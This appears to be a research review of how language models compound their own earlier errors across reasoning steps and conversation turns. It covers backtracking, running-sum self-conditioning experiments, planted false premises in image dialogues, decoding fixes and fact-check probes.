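Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With "Wait", the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B that does not reason at length rose from 11.7% accuracy to 86.8%, slightly above the version that does. The models evidently could correct these errors but did not do so unprompted.

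Adding "Wait" may help less in ordinary use. Every item in the test contains an error, so the score doesn't penalize changing a correct answer, which was the problem Huang and colleagues ran into. "Wait" also has to go inside the model's own answer, where users of most commercial models can't write. Sending it as a new message is a different intervention, closer to the review prompts that failed.

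The third reason is that most of the errors were not the tested model's own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. He regards this as a lower bound on the share of errors they knew enough to catch. Both figures are far below the snowball rates reported by Zhang and colleagues, who chose questions likely to produce simple false claims and then asked about each claim directly.

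### Training models to withdraw mistakes

Tsui's results support the idea that models rarely backtrack because their training data contains few examples of it. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in datasets for training models after the first phase. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by *reasoning models*, which are trained to reason at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. When he trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

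Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already tested the idea from the start of training, using computer-generated maths problems. Each solution defines a series of quantities, and the model's usual mistake is to start defining one before working out the values it depends on. The researchers inserted the start of such a definition at random points in the training solutions, followed by a special token meaning "go back".

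On one set of the hardest problems, a model trained with a 50% chance of an inserted mistake at each step reached 94% accuracy, compared with 78% for a model trained on the same number of tokens without mistakes. Beam search with as many as 32 beams gave no noticeable improvement. Training on mistakes did not teach the models to make many more of them. At an insertion rate of 20%, they backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

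Ye and colleagues also found signs of unused knowledge in models trained only on correct solutions. Just after such a model named a quantity it could not yet compute, a simple classifier applied to its internal state could detect the mistake about 60% of the time. But light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small share of a model's parameters, did not teach these models to correct themselves. Full retraining did, but it took about as much computation as training from scratch.

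These results are only partly relevant to snowballing. The inserted mistakes were abandoned partway through, so the model never had to withdraw a finished false claim or an argument built on one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also points out that the models had only 124 million parameters. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes a similar method that trains existing models to produce a backtracking token after a wrong step.

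In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the original proposal. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Training did not reward the models for producing the errors.

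Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku it rose by roughly 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to spot planted errors but often missed natural ones, which the researchers took from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

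The planted errors resembled natural ones. For each model, at least 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors appeared word for word among 10,000 errors generated by the program used to plant errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in when errors occur, because the program plants them at random, while a model makes a mistake where its own calculation points to the wrong result and so tends to get the same result when it tries again.

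That finding also limits what we can conclude from Tsui's training result. He measured the improvement mainly on errors that someone else had inserted, the kind that Wu and colleagues' models handled well. A smaller blind spot therefore does not show that a model will retract its own false factorizations.

Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning has worked better because the model practises on its own errors. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* describes how training models to backtrack from unsafe answers had weak effects until the developers added reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is now the usual way to train reasoning models, and these models had small or even negative blind spots in Tsui's test.

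A model can also switch answers before it writes anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the preferred answer of a model that reasons in its internal states instead of in text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. But about half of the switches ended on a wrong answer, and the model never had to withdraw a claim it had already written.

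Backtracking is less useful when the model lacks the fact it needs. In maths, a model that finds a mistake can often work out the right result, but rereading a wrong birthplace does not reveal the right one. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) report in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that training on factual questions can do harm. Reinforcement learning usually bases the reward on the final answer alone. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes it back and then answers correctly, the reward reinforces the whole text, including the false statement.

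Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models this way and collected false claims from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the models chose it before and after the training step that rewarded it. The models chose these claims 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The models learned claims they had retracted about as well as claims they had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model.

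The effect is small, and choosing a false claim from a list is easier than stating it unprompted. But the models also gave the rewarded claims a higher probability when tested without answer options. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes that a model judge how reliable each step of its reasoning is and use only the reliable steps in its answer. That could keep a false claim out of the answer, but the claim would remain in the reasoning, where a reward for the final answer could still reinforce it.

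## A running sum with errors planted in its history

In *ThReadMed-QA*, models got patients' follow-up questions wrong more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one, but a difficult topic could have caused both errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by using a task that stays about equally easy throughout. They also controlled which mistakes appeared in the model's history.

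The task is to keep a running total. At the start, the model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model must add that word's number to the total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies to those three words, in that order, are 88, 57 and −7. The prompt supplies all the facts and the exact procedure, so neither missing knowledge nor a bad plan can explain a failure.

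Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, but they made errors when they had to do both and keep the total up to date.

### How long a model should last

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and each step is independent of the others. The chance of completing H steps without a mistake is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives:

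H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%. Because a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy allows about ten times as many steps, Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. In the experiment, accuracy did not stay constant. All but the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got at most about 95.5% of steps right.

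Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. By this measure, too, accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying an early one into every later total.

### Separating length from errors

Later turns come after more text and usually after more mistakes, and either could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any fall in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further fall as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, because the length has not changed.

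Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct. It fell further as the researchers planted more errors, which is the self-conditioning effect.

Larger models coped much better with length, but planted errors still affected them. Three very large models that answered without reasoning (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues say that self-conditioning grows with model size. Some of that growth may reflect a better starting point, since the accuracy of a model that is almost perfect on a clean history has further to fall.

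They propose that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. The model's earlier answers act as further examples, and if many are wrong, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. Larger models are generally better at picking up such patterns.

A new addition error at turn 100 does not support any earlier error, unlike the false factorizations in the experiment with primes, which supported an answer GPT-4 had already given. An early error can therefore lead to later ones even when the later ones do not justify it.

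Sinha and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect without retraining the models. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, but this works because the task needs only the latest total. Someone discussing a long contract could not easily drop the earlier turns. Telling the model to recheck its total on every turn had mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context and accuracy collapsed sooner.

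To check whether the problem occurs outside this artificial task, the researchers read annotated failures of AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in about 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% on a test of general assistance. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it fails to generate a better one, which would look much like self-conditioning.

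### A wrong number that the model carries forward

The scoring in the running-sum experiment was designed to ignore wrong totals that the model only carried forward. Serval (2026) tested that kind of error directly in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* by having Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a long list of records and number each one. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 records, the model never miscounted.

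Serval then edited one of the model's earlier lines so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct it. This is partly what the task required, since each number is supposed to follow from the last. When Serval put the last correct count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

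A single reminder was less reliable than one before every message. In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each message, which made the count fail in 15 of 20 runs. When a correct reminder was also added before every message, the count failed in none. In a third version, the model made a mistake in 15 of 20 runs and got only one reminder, just after its first mistake. It then returned to the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of those 15 runs, but later went wrong again in 4 of the 8.

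This suggests that a user who corrects an important figure should repeat the correct value in later messages instead of correcting it only once. The evidence comes from one small model and a very simple count, and the reminders were always right because the test program supplied them. A user needs a source for the correct value other than the model's own earlier answers.

### Telling a model to be consistent

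Errors in the history can also affect questions that have nothing to do with each other. A preregistered experiment on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 used two-choice questions such as whether apples are red or blue. Before each question, the conversation showed up to ten others that the model had apparently answered wrongly. (The experimenter first published results distorted by a bug. The figures here are from the corrected version.)

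The experiment compared ten system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. With seven of them, one or two wrong answers in the history made little difference, but each additional one raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points, to about 70% after ten. These seven included a prompt with no extra instruction, one telling the model that it always answers correctly, and one telling it that it has an IQ of 1000.

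Another prompt told the model to answer consistently with its previous answers, and added that if the previous answer was incorrect, all future answers should be incorrect too. With this prompt, GPT-3.5's error rate was above 90% whenever the history contained four or more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 was partly following instructions, so an ordinary request to be consistent would probably do less harm. The silly wrong answers in the history may also have suggested that the user wanted wrong answers, even without any such instruction.

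A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones even when the prompt doesn't ask it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this in 22 open models with up to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong put "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token, so any difference in the later answer had to come from the first one.

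The first answer affected the second across the models, but not always in the same direction. For some pairs of questions, a "Yes" made the next "Yes" less likely. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing only the system prompt largely reversed the direction of the effect. Most of the questions were matters of judgement, and some influence is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may have grounds to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The experiment therefore shows that earlier answers affect later ones, but not how often this causes mistakes.

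Telling a model to "stay consistent with your earlier answers" is risky because the instruction applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. It is safer to name what should stay the same, such as the terminology, the format or the figures in an attached document. The prompt could also ask the model to correct an earlier answer if it turns out to be wrong, although none of these experiments tested that wording.

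### What reasoning models did differently

Sinha and colleagues repeated the turn-100 test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy stayed about the same regardless of how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models focus on getting the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or the history may have mattered less because the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and left only the totals. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In principle, the models didn't need those answers, because the user's messages still listed every word and the dictionary gave every value.

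When the researchers used step-by-step prompting on models without this training, they had to keep earlier reasoning in the conversation because Gemma 3 stopped reasoning when it was removed. Gemma 3 still self-conditioned when they filled the history with computer-generated reasoning that contained errors. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tests therefore differed both in how developers had trained the models and in what the history contained.

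Finding out which difference mattered would require testing a reasoning model with its earlier flawed reasoning left in the context. The result shows that some reasoning models can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns, but not that they can ignore wrong reasoning, so it may not apply to products that keep earlier reasoning in the context.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, which requires about 99.99% accuracy per step by the horizon formula. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 numbers, which requires about 99.95%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models.

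### Wrong solutions to the same problem

Reasoning offers less protection when the earlier mistake concerns the problem the model is still trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on maths, science and programming problems. They gave the models one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own solution. Most models still did worse than they did without a draft.

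The table shows some of the results on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each model answered every problem 16 times.

| Model | Correct with no draft | With one wrong draft | With two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
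| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 32.7% |

The strongest models lost little or no accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. The Qwen3 results are especially useful for comparison because models from the same family ignored wrong totals in the running-sum test. An old total is only a number and the next step is easy, whereas a draft is a complete argument about a hard problem, and the prompt asks the model to read it carefully. A false claim earlier in an answer is more like the draft, so the running-sum result is not good evidence that reasoning stops snowballing.

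Even when the prompt told the models that a draft was wrong and warned against copying it, their accuracy on most tests remained well below the level without a draft. Some models recovered when they worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly even then. In a number puzzle, the researchers compared the structure of solutions and found that the models' new attempts resembled the wrong draft more closely than their independent attempts did.

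Two choices in the experiment limit how directly these figures apply to everyday use. Cheng and colleagues selected problems that good open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which leaves more room for a draft to do harm. The drafts also came from a few of those open models, so a model was often given another model's mistakes. But GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate even when it repeatedly revised its own answers in the same conversation. Its accuracy rose when the researchers instead started over several times and took the most common answer.

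Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar effect in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model 43 questions about geometric shapes, showed it a wrong answer to each as its own earlier reply, and asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. All three models did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

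In tests on smaller open models, the damage generally grew as the same mistake appeared more often. After ten repetitions on a set of hard science questions, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. The researchers picked that answer at random from three wrong options, so about a third would have matched by chance. A model's accuracy without planted errors was also a poor predictor of how well it would resist them, since models often failed on questions they could otherwise answer reliably.

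Nam and colleagues then trained three small models on conversations containing planted mistakes. When the context included wrong earlier replies, the models' accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training did not reliably help the models improve over several attempts of their own. A model may keep failing because it follows its earlier mistakes or because it cannot solve the problem, and this training addressed only the first cause.

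### Errors inside the reasoning itself

A reasoning model can also make a mistake partway through its reasoning and build on it before the user sees an answer. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, planted an error in one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there.

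Most of Jia and Mu's results are for Gemma-2-9B, an older model that writes out its steps but was not built as a reasoning model. The planted error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. These rates are not entirely comparable, because the maths errors were changed numbers or operations and the others were false statements. They therefore also planted number errors in harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those led to wrong answers. How hard the task was for the model mattered far more than the type of error.

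On the easy maths problems, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the planted mistake, which left a false step in the explanation. A user who checks only the final answer would miss it, and one who relies on the explanation could be misled. On the harder problems, the model depended more on its written steps, so a mistake in them harmed its accuracy more.

Jia and Mu also tested a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The small model carried planted errors through to the answer less often, and the difficulty of the task made less difference. This fits the view that training on long reasoning helps models recover, but some of the errors still affected the answer.

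Models may find it harder to recover from natural mistakes than from these planted ones. The small models that Wu and colleagues trained on planted errors often failed to recognise their own errors. Jia and Mu also used only problems that the model had already solved, so it was capable of reasoning through them correctly. A model that makes a mistake unprompted may not be able to solve the problem at all.

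## Six-turn conversations about an image

When a user asks a model about a photograph, the photograph stays in the context for the whole conversation, so the model can check every answer against it instead of relying on its earlier replies. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this when the conversation starts to contradict the image. They built 4,992 six-turn conversations about real photographs and ran 11 models on a random 2,000 of them.

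### One conversation, turn by turn

To build a conversation, the researchers reduced an image to short facts about its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They then made some of these facts false but plausible, for example by changing a cheetah to a leopard or red to orange.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat asleep on a blue sofa. This example is invented, but it follows the question types that Jiang and colleagues describe. The first question is what animal is in the picture, and the second is about details such as the colour of the sofa. The third question is "Why is the dog running?" A correct reply has to point out that there is no dog.

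The fourth question asks where "it" is going, without naming the dog. The fifth asks for a conclusion, such as whether the dog is running because something frightened it. The answer "probably a loud noise" is consistent with the conversation but wrong about the photograph. In the sixth turn, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

The table gives the share of correct answers at each turn for five of the models.

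| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05% | 37.45% | 61.25% | 59.45% | 65.15% | 76.35% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 38.95% | 46.70% | 51.85% | 49.35% | 77.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25% | 34.95% | 50.95% | 24.25% | 10.60% | 74.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.30% | 26.95% | 32.75% | 8.60% | 3.15% | 46.90% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 31.60% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 33.10% |

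Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) started with similar accuracy. At turn 5, Gemini got about nine in ten answers wrong and GPT-5 got about half wrong, while Kimi did as well as it had at the start. All 11 models improved at turn 6.

### Does looking again bring the image back?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. They argue that a model relies more on the text as the conversation gets longer, and that instructing it to look again restores the influence of the image.

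The image is still in the model's input at turn 6, and most of the models could evidently use it. But the experiment does not show that the earlier text had made the models use the image less, or that the instruction reversed this, because the question is different at each turn and the one at turn 6 may be easier.

Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points at turn 6, even though it had not fallen by turn 5 and so had nothing to recover from. Nine of the 11 models also scored higher at turn 6 than at turn 1, when the conversation contained no earlier text. The instruction might make models more careful than they were at the start, but easier questions at turn 6 would produce the same result.

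Differences in difficulty also seem to explain much of the drop at turn 2, where every model lost between 19 and 30 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this drop to the short history already interfering with the image, and note that some misleading premises appear in the first two turns. But turn 2 also asks about finer details than turn 1, and Kimi K2.5 recovered most of its loss at turn 3, even though the history was longer and the question contained an outright falsehood.

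As a check, the researchers removed turn 1 or turn 2 at random. The pattern of falls and recoveries kept its shape but moved earlier, so the collapse does not depend on the false premise arriving at turn 3. Differences in question difficulty could still explain the pattern, because the hard and easy questions moved earlier too.

A direct test would compare the same model's answers to the turn-6 question under three conditions: with only the image, after the five earlier turns, and after those turns with the instruction to look again. Jiang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

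### Whose mistake the model is following

In these conversations the user introduces the false premise and keeps repeating it, whereas in the experiment with primes GPT-4 made the first mistake itself. A model that answers wrongly here may therefore be agreeing with the user rather than with its own earlier error. It might also get the turn-5 question wrong even if it were the first question of a new conversation.

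Separating these causes requires knowing whether the history contained each model's own replies or scripted ones. Jiang and colleagues do not say which, even in the appendix. Their dataset includes a correct and a false reply for every turn. A later passage refers to models treating "generated history" as true, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the history contained the models' own replies.

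The meaning of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results depends on whether the conversation history contained its own replies or scripted false ones. Its accuracy fell from 50.95% at turn 3 to 24.25% at turn 4, so in at least a quarter of the conversations it got turn 3 right and turn 4 wrong. If the history contained its own replies, Gemini rejected the false premise in those conversations, then accepted it when the user assumed it again. That would be a failure to maintain a correct position, which is a different problem from snowballing. If the replies were scripted, the test is closer to the running-sum experiment, in which planted errors produced self-conditioning.

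Errors tended to occur in the same conversations. GPT-5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23.25% of cases, about twice the 12% expected from its scores on each turn if the turns were independent. Snowballing would produce this, but so would some images being harder than others.

The scores also depend on GPT-5, which graded every model, including itself. GPT-5's task in the published grading prompt was only to check whether an answer had the same meaning as a reference text, and the prompt does not mention the image. A correct answer that left out a detail in the reference could therefore fail, which may have lowered some scores at turn 2. GPT-5's grades had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. Any bias GPT-5 had towards its own answers was not enough to put it first at turns 3 to 5, where Kimi K2.5 scored higher.

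### The same question with and without a false description

In an earlier study, *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the comparison that *MM-Snowball* lacks. They asked each model the same question about the same image under different conditions. Their test, MMHalSnowball, contains 4,973 examples. In one, a photograph shows a sheep to the right of a dog. The conversation begins with a description, presented as the model's own, that calls the sheep a cow. The user then asks what animal is to the right of the dog.

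The researchers also asked the question with no earlier conversation, after a correct description, and after an exchange unrelated to the details of the image. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

| Model | Question alone | After an unrelated exchange | After a correct description | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24% | 65.35% | 89.28% | 14.96% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 74.60% | 87.77% | 20.03% |
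| CogVLM | 75.17% | 74.68% | 93.20% | 2.63% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | not reported | not reported | 52.00% |

The false description caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, since an unrelated exchange lowered these models' accuracy by only a few points. Correct descriptions raised accuracy well above its level with the question alone. So when the conversation contained an answer, the models mostly used it, whether or not it matched the picture.

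GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, lost only 8.5 points and sometimes corrected the description. That figure may understate the harm, because GPT-4V refused to answer about 12% of the questions when asked them on their own, which lowered its starting score.

The descriptions in this test were scripted, but Zhong and colleagues first ran a smaller trial with real errors. They asked GPT-4V and two open models to describe images, waited for a mistake, and then asked a question related to it, both in the same conversation and separately. Of the questions it answered correctly when asked separately, GPT-4V repeated its earlier mistake in the conversation on 59.1%, LLaVA-1.5 on 74.5% and mPLUG-Owl2 on 73%. The percentages suggest that each model faced only a few dozen such questions. Even so, this trial is the closest of these tests to snowballing as Zhang and colleagues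 defined it, because the first mistake was the model's own.

### Reducing the weight of the conversation

Zhong and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing how the program picks tokens. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score. Their method, *Residual Visual Decoding*, calculates the scores once from the whole conversation and once from only the image and the current question, and then mixes them:

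final score = (1 − α) × score from the whole conversation + α × score from the image and question

The program sets the weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, by comparing the model's prediction from the image and question with its prediction from the question alone. If adding the image changes the prediction a lot, the answer probably depends on the image, so α goes up and the earlier conversation counts for less. If the image makes little difference, the answer may depend on something said earlier, so α stays low.

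The study's summary says the method can mitigate "more than 24%" of snowballed hallucinations. The figure comes from the flip rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly when they are asked on their own but answers with the planted error after the false description. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the flip rate fell from 78.21% to 53.52%, a drop of 24.69 percentage points, or just under a third. The drops were larger for the other two models tested.

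Accuracy improved less than one might expect from the flip rate. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 14.96% to 32.84%, still less than half of its 71.24% on the question alone. Deleting the false description would have worked much better, but it would also have removed anything useful in the conversation. To check whether the new method also lost useful information, the researchers hid a six-digit number in the earlier text and asked for it later. Accuracy on that task fell by 0.7 to 6 points with the new method.

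Zhong and colleagues also tested adding "Please answer the question based on the given image" to the question. This did not help any of the three models, and their accuracy after a false description fell by up to about 2 points. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and the researchers suspected that they could not follow complex instructions. Larger models may respond better, but the result is a reason to doubt that the instruction to look again caused all of the recovery at turn 6.

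### Why the fix failed in longer conversations

Jiang and colleagues tried Residual Visual Decoding on their six-turn conversations, and it made almost no difference. At turn 5, LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed at 0.50% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 3.15% to 3.30%.

Their own method, *Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification* (CAVR), uses the same mixture of scores and adds a second step inside the model. When the model's prediction at an intermediate layer is too uncertain, CAVR finds the parts of the image most relevant to what the model is processing and mixes them into that layer's output again. Neither method requires retraining, but both need access to the model's internal calculations, so a user can't apply them through a chat window.

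CAVR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%. On 2,000 conversations, that is 70 correct answers instead of 63, a difference that could easily be chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 10 correct answers to 13. Accuracy declined nearly as steeply with CAVR as without it, although Jiang and colleagues describe the method as significantly flattening the decline.

The likely reason is where the false claim appears. In the 2024 test, it was in the earlier description and the final question was neutral, so giving less weight to the conversation also gave less weight to the error. In the six-turn test, the questions themselves contain false premises. Even without the history, "Since the dog is running, what frightened it?" still implies that there is a dog. If the history were the main cause of the errors at turn 5, reducing its influence should have helped more. The failure of both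 fixes therefore suggests that many of those errors came from the wording of the current question, although the program may also have given the image too little weight.

A user who suspects a mistake should ask about the image again without repeating the disputed claim. For example, the user could ask "What animals are in this photograph?" rather than "Look again and tell me why the dog is running," which repeats the error. If the answer matters, asking in a new session with the image attached is safer, because the models in the 2024 study did far better without the false description. The user then has to repeat any earlier information the question depends on, but should leave out the model's description of the image. It also makes sense to ask about the original passage of a contract or report instead of the model's summary, although these two studies tested only images.

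## Asking simple factual questions before the main question

A *fact-check probe* is a simple question with a checkable answer that the user asks the model before the main question. The user asks two to four probes on the same subject as the main question and checks the replies against a source other than the model. If the replies are right, the user asks the main question. If one is wrong, the user can supply the correct fact, or decide that the model doesn't know the subject well enough and stop.

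Nobody appears to have directly tested whether this procedure reduces snowballing. The evidence for it comes from experiments with related methods, most of which measured accuracy or the ability to recognize unfamiliar subjects.

### The senator question in steps

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, it answered yes and named John P. Hale. A user who starts with simple factual questions would ask which senators the state has had and compare the reply with an official list. The user would then ask where each senator studied, starting with Hale, before asking whether any of them had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

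A probe that is too general can miss a false claim. GPT-4 was right about Hale's college but made a false claim about law school. Asked "Where did Hale study?", it could answer "Bowdoin" and not mention law school. The probe "Which colleges and law schools did Hale attend?" asks about both.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses similar questions to build training data, and its rules for writing them also suit the questions a user asks before the main one. Each question must make sense on its own, must not hint at the answer, and must require the whole fact. "Did Hale attend Bowdoin?" breaks the second rule because a model could say yes without knowing anything about him.

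A few probes are not enough to answer the senator question, because the correct answer, "No", depends on every senator the state has ever had. Even if the model answers the first probes correctly, it still has to check the remaining senators. A question about a single person is easier to cover with probes.

### Delay and recalled facts

Asking simple factual questions first could help in three ways. Wrong replies can reveal that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The model also does some of the work before it commits to an answer to the main question. Correct replies put relevant facts into the context.

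The step-by-step experiment supports the second and third of these but can't distinguish between them. GPT-4 answered every senator question correctly when it wrote out its reasoning first. That reasoning presumably named senators and their colleges, as answers to simple factual questions would. If a model already reasons well, the main benefit of asking those questions separately may be that the user can check the facts before the model draws a conclusion.

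Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the effect of extra text from the effect of recalled facts. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, on two sets of mostly simple factual questions. In one condition, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the text mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

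The researchers then extracted the facts the model had recalled in its reasoning and removed any statement that revealed the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given these facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. In one example, it wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when the context included the facts it had recalled about the first nine kings.

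This is close to what a probe does, except that the model chose which facts to recall. A user may choose less useful ones.

Two older prompting methods also have the model state facts before it answers. *Self-Ask* has the model write and answer its own follow-up questions, and *RECITE* has it write out relevant passages from memory. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on two Qwen models against other ways of answering. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions that require combining several facts, and on four other sets, three of which need only one fact per question.

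| Model | Method | Three multi-fact sets | Four further sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct answer | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step-by-step prompt | 24.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-Ask | 28.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RECITE | 28.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct answer | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Built-in reasoning | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Ask | 31.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | RECITE | 30.9% | 37.2% |

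Both methods beat a direct answer on average, but Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning did better than either on the four additional sets. A reasoning model may already recall much of what a probe would bring out. Every prompt in the comparison included up to ten retrieved facts related to the question, so the results do not depend on the model's memory alone.

### When a probe answer is wrong

Recalled facts help only if they are right. Gekhman and colleagues sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning 100 times per question, then used the same model with web search to check each fact separately. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of samples with at least one wrong fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

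Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared samples for the same question, the difference was smaller but did not disappear.

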